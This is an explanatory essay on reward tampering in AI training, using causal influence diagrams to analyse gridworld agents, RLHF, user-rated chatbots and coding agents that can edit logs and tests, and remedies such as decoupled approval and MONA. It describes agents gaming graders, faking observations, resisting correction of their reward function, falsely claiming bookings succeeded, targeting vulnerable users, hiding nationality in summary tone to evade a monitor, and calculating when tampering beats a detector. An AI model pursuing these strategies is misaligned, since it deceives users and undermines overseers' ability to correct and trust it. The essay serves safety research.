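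The premise that control yields more reward than the task also depends on the rest of the training objective, such as the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty, with strength β, gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and 5 percent of the starting model's replies contain an inflated grade of 1. If the other replies have honest grades of 0.2, the best policy inflates about 99 percent of the time. If the honest grades are 0.75, it inflates about 39 percent of the time. The penalty therefore reduces inflation most where honest work already earns a high reward, and has little effect on tasks the model does badly.

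Basing the reward on an external measure removes a model's direct incentive to inflate its own grades. Africa and Ting caution that this might not be enough for models that understand their situation, because people may use self-grades for other purposes. For example, developers might ignore a model's grades during training but consult them when deciding which version to release. A model that wanted to be deployed would then have a reason to inflate its grades even though they had never affected its reward.

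## Reward tampering in causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and rewards that shows the routes by which an action can affect the reward. A designer can use one to look for links like the one between a model's self-grade and its reward before building anything. Everitt and colleagues applied these diagrams to reward tampering in a paper first published in 2019 and revised in 2021. They expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most locks or encryption on its reward function, so they looked for objectives that would give the agent no reason to tamper.

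### Reading a diagram

Squares in the diagram stand for the agent's decisions, circles for events in the world, and diamonds for the rewards, whose sum the agent tries to maximize. A solid arrow means one thing causally influences another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

The arrows never form a loop, and the analysis depends on directed paths, which only follow arrows forwards. In an example from *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), the season affects both the rain and how long a farmer runs a sprinkler. The path from sprinkler to season to rain isn't directed because its first step goes against an arrow, and running the sprinkler doesn't bring rain.

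An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it raises its reward. Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path leads from one of the agent's decisions, through X, to a reward. For the cellar controller that gets its reward from a "dry" reading, there are two such paths:

- action → cellar → reading → reward
- action → height of the sensor → reading → reward

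The controller can't have an instrumental goal about the rain, which affects the reading, because no path leads from the action to the rain. The pump may wake the neighbours every night as a side effect, but the controller can't have an instrumental goal about their sleep either, because no path leads from their sleep to the reward.

That leaves the cellar, the sensor's height and the reading as candidates. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact definition for models with a single decision. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Now let X alone take the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still responds to the actual decision. The agent has an incentive to control X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, such a change would alter its expected reward:

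$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here U is the total reward, and U with the subscript is the total reward when only X responds to d. The controller's best action is to lift the sensor, which gives a reward of 1. If the sensor had stayed on the floor, as it does when the controller leaves the pump off, the expected reward would have been 0.73, so the controller has an incentive to control the sensor's height. If the cellar had been as dry as the pump would make it, with the sensor in the air, the reward would still have been 1. The controller therefore has no incentive to control the cellar, even though the cellar lies on a directed path to the reward.

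A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't show that one is present. *Agent Incentives* proves both halves of the criterion. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward, then either the decision can't change X or X can't change the reward, so the two expected values are equal. If there is such a path, some choice of probabilities and rewards for that diagram creates the incentive, but other choices may not. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. The designer has to know the causal structure before drawing them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that a formal definition of intention has similar graphical criteria.

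*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this work to argue that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify human enforcement when the enforcement stands between the agent and its goal. The argument depends heavily on that condition, because an arrow from the agent's action to the enforcers does not by itself mean that the agent gains anything by interfering with them.

A refinement of this analysis separates incentives for control from incentives for better information. Suppose the controller reads a barometer before deciding whether to pump, and the barometer can affect the reward only through that decision. The controller then has a reason to keep the barometer accurate, but no reason to bias its reading. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes the same distinction with a fitness tracker. An agent may want to influence physical activity directly,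 but the step count and the tracker's firmware only for the information they provide. In the 2019 version of their analysis, Everitt and colleagues counted only incentives for control as tampering incentives.

### Rocks, diamonds and two kinds of tampering

Their running example is a gridworld, a small board of tiles on which an agent pushes objects around. There are one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. At every step the agent receives

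$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The two parameters start at 1 and −1, the values the user wants. But each parameter has a tile on the board, and stepping on the tile reverses the parameter's sign.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent can deliver the diamond by step 10. If it then stands still, it collects a reward of 90. If it instead visits the rock tile and gets a rock into the goal area by step 26, it collects another 74, for a total of 164. By the user's standard, this second plan is worth 90 − 74 = 16, but a standard reinforcement-learning agent that has learned what the tile does will choose it. In a 20-step episode, the rock would not arrive in time, so the tile would be useless to the agent, although the diagram would have the same arrows.

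Everitt and colleagues split the state of the board into Sₜ, the positions of the agent and the objects, and Θₜ, the parameter settings. The action A₁ can affect the next reward, R₂, by two paths. The user wants the agent to earn reward by the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. Using the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ is tampering, which they describe as changing the objective to match reality, the reverse of what an agent normally does.

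The reward function may also see the board only through an observation, such as a camera image. A second set of parameters then describes how the state produces that observation, and the reward becomes

$$R_t = R\big(O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t);\, \Theta^R_t\big)$$

Reward function tampering changes Θᴿ, the rule that scores what the camera shows. Input tampering changes Θᴼ, the relation between the board and the image. An agent that only exploits a mistake in R changes neither, so it is gaming the reward.

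Everitt and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the board where a word specifies which objects earn reward and the agent can push the word aside. A standard agent soon learned to push it aside and collected rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. Another agent, which judged its options by what the word currently specified, left the word in place. It earned less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds. A developer who looked only at the reward would therefore have preferred the agent that tampered.

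### Judging by the current reward function

The second agent in that experiment illustrates the main remedy for function tampering. Before each action, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. This requires query access, meaning that the agent can find out what reward the function would give for any imagined state without going there. In the example, the current function scores the plan with the rock at 16 and standing still at 90, so the agent leaves the tile alone. The agent might have been better off starting with a different function, but no causal path leads from its actions to a function that was already in place.

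Learning to predict the reward signal does not prevent tampering. An agent that has stepped on the rock tile a few times by accident can correctly learn that doing so leads to high rewards, and it would then plan to do it again. To avoid this, the agent must work out what the current reward function would give, which can differ from the reward that will actually arrive.

Even so, the function may change later, by accident or because the user edits it, and the agent's actions will serve the new function from then on. The designer has to decide whether the agent should take this into account.

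An agent that plans for the change to its reward function has a reason to prevent it. The path runs A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the first reward function, Θ₁, determines R₃. If Θ₂ rewards rocks, the agent's next action will bring rocks, which earn a low reward under Θ₁. Because that action will serve a different goal, the diagram represents it as another agent's decision, and the agent has an incentive to control Θ₂. It will stay off the tiles and defend them from intruders. Unfortunately, it also has a reason to stop its user from correcting a mistake in the reward function. The path represents Omohundro's argument that agents protect their utility functions.

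In the other design, the agent ignores the change and chooses A₁ as though all its later actions would also serve Θ₁, though they may not. If they did, knowing Θ₂ wouldn't help it choose A₂, so the designer can delete the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ in the diagram of the agent's beliefs. No path then leads from Θ₂ to a reward, so the agent has no reason to tamper with its future reward function or resist a correction.

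The agent has no reason to protect its reward function either. If the shortest route to the diamond crosses a parameter tile, the agent walks over it and afterwards works towards the opposite result. It may also do things that no later correction can undo. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent predicts that its user will want only a million diamonds, but its current function rewards every diamond, so it starts the process anyway. According to *The Veto Variable*, an earlier analysis of self-modifying agents found a similar risk from indifference. A designer could add a penalty for stepping on the tiles, but nobody knows whether such penalties can cover everything that matters in a more complicated environment.

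Common training methods may lead to one design or the other without anyone choosing it. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best actions will follow, so an agent trained this way may ignore a future change of goal. SARSA uses the actions the agent actually takes, so its agent may learn to anticipate the change.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

The claim that an agent has no reason to tamper if it ignores the change assumes that the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative about the world. Each assumption excludes a causal path from the diagram that could give the agent a reason to tamper.

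A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It is not private if someone else can read the agent's code and respond to it. Suppose a dealer offers a second diamond to any agent whose reward function penalizes breaking a promise to him. An agent that wants diamonds now has a reason to add the penalty, because the diagram contains the path Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃. Everitt and colleagues mention contracts between programs that can inspect each other. Another example is Omohundro's agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and shows it to an opponent.

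A state-based reward function scores only the positions of rocks and diamonds, not how the parameters will be set. Suppose a careless designer instead writes a function that adds 5 whenever the rock parameter equals 1. That function scores flipping the tile higher than leaving it alone, so an agent can use its current reward function, as the remedy requires, and still tamper.

The last assumption is that the agent learns nothing useful from the reward function about facts it can't otherwise observe. Suppose that whenever the forecast is dry, the householder resets the pump controller's reward function to penalize electricity use. The controller can't see the forecast, but it can infer it from the new setting. The arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ is then useful even to an agent that ignores changes of goal, so we can't delete it. The controller may then have a reason to get the householder to reset the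 function every evening, to learn about the weather. This incentive may be harmless, but it contradicts the claim that the agent has no interest in its future reward function.

### Learning what the user wants

Designers often can't write the reward function, so they let an agent learn it from feedback while it works. The agent may then influence the feedback. In this analysis, that is a form of function tampering, because the feedback determines the reward function.

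In the matching version of the gridworld, the user may want diamonds, rocks, both, or neither, with an even chance of wanting each. The grid contains an expert, who reports the user's wishes correctly, and a fool, who is harder to reach and approves of everything. A simple reward model takes the answer from whoever the agent has asked as correct.

Suppose the agent can bring one diamond and one rock to the goal area. If it asks the expert, it brings only what the user wants and averages a reward of 1 per step. If it asks the fool, it brings both and gets 2 per step from the learned reward function, though the objects are worth 0 to the user on average. Once both objects are in place, the extra reward soon makes up for a longer walk, so the standard agent asks the fool.

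Judging outcomes by the current reward function helps only if the agent ignores future changes to that function. Everitt and colleagues imagine an expert and a fool who chase the agent to give it their opinions. An agent that plans for a change of goal runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it adopts the expert's view and then flees only from the fool. An agent that ignores changes has no reason to flee or to prefer either adviser, so it wanders until it meets one. Wandering usually works if the expert is easier to reach, but the agent won't make an effort to learn.

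Direct learning gives the agent that motive. The agent's reward depends on what the user actually wants, which the agent never observes, and the feedback is only evidence about it. An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule can't plan to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction, because its expected future belief equals its present one. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user wants rocks. It expects the expert's answer to move that probability to 1 or 0 with equal chance, which averages 0.5. It expects the fool to say yes whatever the truth is, so the fool's answer leaves the probability at 0.5. Asking the expert is therefore still worth 1 per step, but asking the fool is now worth 0. The agent's only remaining incentive is to make the feedback more informative, so it has a reason to keep the user able to supply it.

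All this depends on the designer correctly describing how likely each kind of feedback is in each situation. The agent can't learn this from experience, since it never sees the user's wishes and so can't compare them with what people told it. If the designer gives the fool the same credibility as the expert, the agent may ask both and average the answers. Its belief will then drift towards "the user wants everything", even though the agent expects no drift.

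A counterfactual reward function needs less from this description. The designer picks a safe policy, for example one that only ever walks around the left half of the board, where the expert lives. The agent scores a plan in three steps:

1. It predicts what the plan would do to the board and what feedback it would bring.
2. Using everything it has learned, it works out what feedback the safe policy would have received instead.
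3. It trains a simple reward model on that hypothetical feedback and uses it to score the states that the real plan would produce.

The agent can't change the feedback the expert would have given under the safe policy, however often it visits the fool. Real feedback still helps the agent work out the hypothetical feedback, so it still has an incentive to gather information, as with direct learning. The reward model doesn't need to correct for tampering, because nobody has tampered with the hypothetical feedback. The second step is difficult because it requires a causal model accurate enough to predict what would have happened under a policy the agent didn't follow.

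Ward, Everitt and colleagues later described a more general version, the path-specific objective. The designer marks the parts of the world that the agent should not try to influence, such as a user's preferences, and the agent's objective is calculated as if those parts had responded to a baseline decision instead of the agent's actual one. The agent then doesn't try to change the preferences or to keep them fixed. An agent penalized for any change, by contrast, might stop a user from developing new interests. But the preferences may still change as a side effect, so the method doesn't prevent echo chambers.

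### When the agent can change the input

For input tampering, the reward function receives only the nine tiles on and around the agent. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to this view, and the fakes move with the agent, like a small picture taped in front of a camera. A standard agent can collect fake diamonds until they fill the view and then stand by the goal area, which now appears to contain diamonds. The agent also navigates by this view, so it does best to memorize the route before filling the view with fakes. The tampering path is A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

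Using the current reward function doesn't remove the path for input tampering. The delusion box that Ring and Orseau described is the extreme case. In a more ordinary case, an experiment had people judge whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to place the hand so that it only looked like a grasp. Everitt and colleagues list this as input tampering, but the classification depends heavily on the modeller. Since the hand's position is part of the state S and the camera worked normally, one could also say that Θᴼ never changed and the agent was gaming the reward.

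A history-based reward can be zero for diamonds seen after a visit to the fake-diamond tile, much as a designer could patch the cellar controller's function for the raised sensor. But the path from the action to the observation to the reward remains, so the diagram doesn't rule out the goal of faking observations. An agent that finds a way to fake them that the function doesn't recognize will have a reason to use it.

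Belief-based rewards, which develop Hibbard's proposal, remove the path by making the reward depend on what the agent believes about the board. Everitt and colleagues draw this diagram from the agent's point of view, with rewards attached to the states as the agent believes them to be. An observation is evidence about a state but doesn't cause it, so it can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence observations to gain information, but none to tape pictures to the camera.

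The reward function can still misread the agent's beliefs. An agent that represents the board well will probably represent the fake diamonds too, perhaps with no clear boundary between the two, and a function that reads the wrong part will reward the fakes. The agent may also change how it represents the board as it learns, and the function would then have to change too. The agent should score a plan by what it now believes the plan would bring about. If it scored the plan by what it would believe afterwards, it could raise its score by making itself believe that the goal area was full of diamonds.

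The remedies for tampering with the reward function and with its input can be combined. For example, an agent could use its current reward function to score its current beliefs about future states. It would then have no instrumental goal of tampering with Θᴿ or Θᴼ, as long as the assumptions behind both remedies hold.

### Online learning and the choice of reward

The analysis covers agents that learn online, improving as they act and receive rewards. Many developers instead train a system before deploying it. If a deployed model's parameters no longer change, it can't learn from the results of tampering, and whether it tampers depends on what it learned earlier. Everitt and colleagues treat incentives as a guide to how agents would behave in the limit of increasing capability, but accept that actual behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance.

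They also leave open how to specify a good reward function. Suppose the gridworld's designer had mistakenly set the rock parameter to 1 at the start. An agent that judged every plan by its current reward function and its honest beliefs would never touch the parameter tiles or cover the camera, but it would still fill the goal area with rocks.

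## Causal diagrams of training with human feedback and automated graders

Under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, an instrumental goal must lie on a directed path from a decision to a reward. They illustrated this mostly with gridworlds, but it applies to any diagram of decisions and rewards. The diagrams of the first four training setups below use the criterion for language models and do not come from their paper.

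In these diagrams, the square is an output and the diamonds are the scores that the training algorithm credits to that output. A path from the square to a diamond therefore shows what the algorithm could reinforce, but it doesn't show whether the trained model has a matching goal.

### Single replies to a frozen reward model

In ordinary RLHF, a dotted arrow runs from the prompt to the reply, because the model reads the prompt before it answers. Solid arrows run to the score from the prompt, the reply and the reward model's parameters. The annotators' earlier judgments have an arrow to the parameters. Only one path leads from the model's decision to the score:

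- reply → score

The annotators made their judgments before this stage of training began, and the reward model's parameters stay fixed, so the reply can't affect either. This rules out tampering with the reward function or the feedback behind it. Input tampering is also ruled out, because the reward model's input is the reply itself rather than a log or camera image that the language model could falsify.

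Gaming remains because it affects the score through the same arrow, reply → score, as good advice does. For example, if the reward model overrates padded replies, padding raises the score. The diagram shows that the score depends on the reply, but not whether it does so in the way the developers intended. A reply that tells a language-model judge to award full marks also acts through this arrow. It counts as gaming in this diagram because it leaves the judge's parameters unchanged, though many people would call it an attack on the judge.

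The KL penalty adds another diamond but no path through the grader.

The missing arrows represent assumptions about the software. If the grader ran code from the reply on the machine that stores the reward model, the diagram would need an arrow from the reply to the reward model's parameters, and tampering with them could increase the reward.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Suppose the developers now ask annotators to compare the trained model's replies, fit a new reward model to the answers and train again. An early reply then has two paths to a score:

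- early reply → its own score
- early reply → new comparisons → new parameters → later scores

Early replies can affect later scores through the longer path. If they accustom the annotators to a confident style, the next reward model may score that style more highly. But the training algorithm reinforces an early reply through this path only if later scores count towards that reply. In the REINFORCE formula, the weight on a reply is its own score minus a baseline. That weight doesn't include a score that some other reply gets next month, so the later score is a circle, not a diamond, in the diagram for the early reply.

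For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 and later replies also score 0.7. A manipulative reply, which shifts the annotators' taste, scores 0.6 but raises later scores to 0.9. An algorithm that counts only a reply's own score favours the honest reply. If it also counted a later score with weight γ, the honest reply would total 0.7 + 0.7γ and the manipulative one 0.6 + 0.9γ, so the algorithm would favour the manipulative reply when γ exceeded 0.5.

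It can be hard to tell which scores a training process counts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive later. They say an incentive for this behavior is present if the behavior would raise performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

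They built two tests in which an incentive is present but should stay hidden. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current average squared error but reduces the error on the next step.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

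| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that considers only the current reward should defect and average −0.5, although it would average 0 if it always cooperated.

Simple learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though each learner still optimized only its immediate result, because the selection step favoured learners whose earlier choices had improved their present situation.

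Cooperation also arose without a longer time horizon. In three of five runs, Q-learning with no population-based training and no weight on future rewards kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so the rewards it received were mostly −0.5 for repeated defection and 0 for repeated cooperation. Its estimates therefore mixed the effect of the current move with that of the previous one.

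As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This reduced failures to near the level of simple learners in most versions of the tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further.

These were very small systems, but developers of language models also select among versions. Suppose they train ten models on immediate scores and keep the one with the best ratings after a month of use. The selection depends on later ratings even though no single update did, so the longer path in the diagram now leads to something the whole process optimizes.

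### Conversations that the user scores

In a conversation with a chatbot, the user may also be the grader and press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The user's state then lies between the reply and the score. There are three main paths:

- reply → the user's situation → what the user observes → rating
- reply → what the user believes → rating
- reply → what the user wants or feels → rating

A travel assistant can affect its rating by changing the user's situation, as when it books the right flight, or by changing the user's beliefs, as when it falsely claims to have booked it. The false claim is gaming for the same reason that a coding agent's false report is. Changing what the user wants is closer to reward function tampering, because the user's preferences play the role of the parameters Θᴿ. All three paths can operate within one conversation, even if rewards from later rounds of training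 don't count.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adds the user's state, θ, to the standard decision process. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), where s and s′ are the environment's states before and after action a, and θ covers anything that affects the user's evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ as well as s, so the designer has to decide which version of the user should score each step.

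Their example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The content is worth −100 to Bob as he is now, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, to whom it is worth 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to him as he is now, three steps of conspiracy content have these totals:

| Who scores each step | Total for showing it three times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show it |
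| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show it |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to scoring by the preferences Bob ends up with, because annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. Scoring with a reward model that developers fit to a user's preferences and then freeze is closer to scoring by the preferences Bob started with.

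Freezing the user's preferences cuts the path through what the user wants, but it has other problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers collected his preferences, the best policy under those preferences is to keep showing him the content, even if he later changes his mind. The system may also change a user's preferences as a side effect. For example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become one, and he then values each further step at −10.

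Counting fewer future steps helps in some cases. If Bob scores each step as he goes, showing him conspiracies raises his scores only from the third step, so an algorithm that optimises one step ahead has no incentive to show them. Counting fewer steps doesn't help with clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and damages trust later. A one-step objective always favours clickbait, whereas a longer one can take the lost trust into account.

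Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One objective accepts a policy only if every possible version of the user prefers it to inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

The best-known experiment on training with user ratings is now mainly of historical interest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in repeated rounds. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four settings:

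- **Therapy-like talks:** the model learned to encourage harmful habits when users wanted encouragement.
- **Bookings:** the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim success or talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice on risky choices:** the model left out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take the risk and rate it well afterwards.
- **Political questions:** the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

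The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had mostly behaved well. Larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

In a version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The diagram represents this with a dotted arrow from the user's traits to the reply. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators have on average.

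A calculation shows how much this arrow matters. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable and rate harmful replies 1 and good replies 0.3, while other users rate them 0 and 0.8. A model that can't tell users apart averages 0.79 if it gives everyone good replies and 0.02 if it gives everyone harmful ones. A model that can tell them apart averages 0.804 by giving harmful replies only to vulnerable users. Training therefore favours targeting, but the average rating rises by just 0.014, so developers who watch that average would hardly notice.

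The remedies in the experiment had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75 percent of the training set, reduced harmful behavior very little but improved scores on safety benchmarks. Another remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking.

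Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they wrote to be exploitable in these ways. The experiment therefore shows how training on such users' ratings affects a model, but not how common such users are. A year later, *Machine Bullshit* found that misleading statements increased after RLHF, which is consistent with the booking result, although those models were not trained on ratings from live users.

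### Agents whose files feed the grader

Suppose the grader of the pump-repair agent reads both the test log and the agent's final report. If the agent can also write to the log and the test script, there are four paths:

- commands → pump program → test results → log → score
- commands → log → score
- commands → test script → log → score
- commands → final report → score

The developers want the agent to raise its score through the pump program. Editing the log is input tampering, and writing a misleading final report is gaming. Editing the test script is reward function tampering if the designer treats the script as part of the scoring rule, and input tampering if the designer treats it as a sensor.

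Training usually gives a whole run one score and applies it to every command, so the command that edited the log gets the same credit as the command that fixed the pump. The tampering is therefore rewarded by the run's own score, whereas in repeated rounds of RLHF it depends on credit from a later score. Testing the program on a protected machine would remove both tampering paths.

When those paths remain, whether tampering pays depends on the numbers. Suppose honest work succeeds with probability 0.3 and scores 1 when it does, so it is worth 0.3. Undetected tampering scores 0.9, and detected tampering scores 0. If d is the probability of detection, tampering pays when

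$$0.9\,(1 - d) > 0.3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d < \frac{2}{3}$$

A detector that catches 60 percent of tampering would therefore leave it worth 0.36, which is still more than honest work.

The threshold depends strongly on how well the agent can do the task. A detection rate above one third is enough if honest work succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the rate must exceed 94 percent if honest work succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Scoring detected tampering −1 instead of 0 lowers the threshold in the original example from two thirds to about 32 percent.

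The relevant detection rate is the rate for the agent's best method of tampering, not the average over all methods. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of tampering overall but only half of the cases where the agent changes the log one line at a time. Tampering that way is worth 0.45, so training can favour it despite the 80 percent average.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* reports the same result in a REALab experiment. A detector trained on labelled examples estimated tampering. This estimate was subtracted from the reward, and the episode ended if it exceeded one half. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two reward blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

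The paper suggests that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a model. This avoids training the model directly against the detector, but doesn't help if the model has learned by other means to tamper in ways the detector misses.

### Decoupled approval

In standard training, the algorithm reinforces an action using a score that the same action may have corrupted. Decoupled approval separates the action that can corrupt the score from the action being reinforced. At each step, the model draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor judges the other, which is called the query. The algorithm then uses this judgment to make the query more or less likely.

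Suppose that carrying out an action can add some amount c to the approval that the algorithm receives, whatever the query was. If δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of query k in state s, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The term with c disappears because c is independent of k, and ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The path from the executed action to the observed approval still exists, but the algorithm doesn't reinforce the executed action.

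For example, suppose a model tampers half of the time. The supervisor gives honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to the observed approval. Under standard training, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Under decoupled approval, the executed action adds an average of 5 to the approval of every queried action, so honest work still leads by 1, with an average of 6 against 5 for tampering.

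The guarantee fails if tampering raises the reward more for tampering queries than for honest ones. For example, tampering might add 10 only to queries where the model also tampers, while honest queries get 1. If the model tampers with probability p, tampering queries average 10p, which is 5 when p is 0.5. Honest queries earn more on average only when p is below 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that tampering won't affect all queries equally in many real settings, but suspect that the method could still work if tampering is rare.

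They tested it on a task in which an agent collects apples in a 3D world and can disturb the blocks that store its feedback. The return is what the agent truly earned:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
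| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training agents on approval, so that they counted only the supervisor's judgment of the present action. Without decoupling, these agents tampered with the blocks when they lay on the way to the apples but did not seek the blocks out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to 6 percent, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain by disturbing the blocks.

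In these experiments, a network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards provided the approval, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps. Human supervisors would be slower and less accurate, and they would also have to judge actions that nobody carried out. For example, a coding agent's supervisor would have to predict what a proposed command would do without seeing its output.

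### Myopic optimization with approval

Farquhar and colleagues cut a different set of paths. Their method, MONA, which kept the grid-world agent from blocking the camera, scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

$$\text{score of action } a_i = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to help.

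"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" includes causal diagrams of ordinary reinforcement learning and of MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has paths through later states to every later reward. MONA leaves those later rewards out of the objective, so training gives the model no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The path from the action to the present approval remains, so training can still reward the model for misleading the overseer about the present step.

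In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. The causal diagram therefore has a path from the tests to the code's score. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Training with MONA led to a lower training reward but better results on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to begin as a bad programmer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

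In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more or less favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance fell sharply, but the performance of the model trained with MONA did not.

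The benefit depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. The researchers also had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals returned, because the diagram now contained the path summary → frozen model's decision → approval. Freezing the copy did not help, since the model in training could still influence its decisions through the summaries.

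MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. The steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. If a developer treated an agent's whole run as one step, MONA wouldn't help, because the agent could edit a log and collect the score within that step.

MONA also keeps the model from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before it turned out to be brilliant. For the systems of early 2025, they preferred better monitoring to MONA, which they proposed for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

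### Incentives in the objective and goals in the model

Cutting a path removes a reason for the training algorithm to reinforce a behavior, but doesn't remove the behavior from a model that already has it. Suppose developers train a model as a coding agent with a writable log, and it learns to edit logs. They then train it on single replies with a frozen reward model. The new objective neither rewards nor penalizes editing logs, so the model may do it again when it next has tools. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about MONA, which removes the incentive for multi-step hacks without guaranteeing that the model won't attempt them.

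An incentive can also be present without the model pursuing it. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality only through tone. The researchers think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, so there were few explicit mentions for training to reinforce.

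Even a model that pursues an incentive may not represent it as a goal. Williams and colleagues asked their trained models to reason before answering, which the models had not done in training. In this reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. They might have believed these justifications or produced them after the fact, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The causal path from the reply to the user's rating is the same in either case.

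## Agents that can change the files and tests that score them

When a grader reads files that a coding agent can write to, the agent can raise its score in several ways without doing the task. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes the same problem in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. An evaluator may rely on the files an agent produces, tests of its code, or other effects of its work, and agents have already exploited all three.

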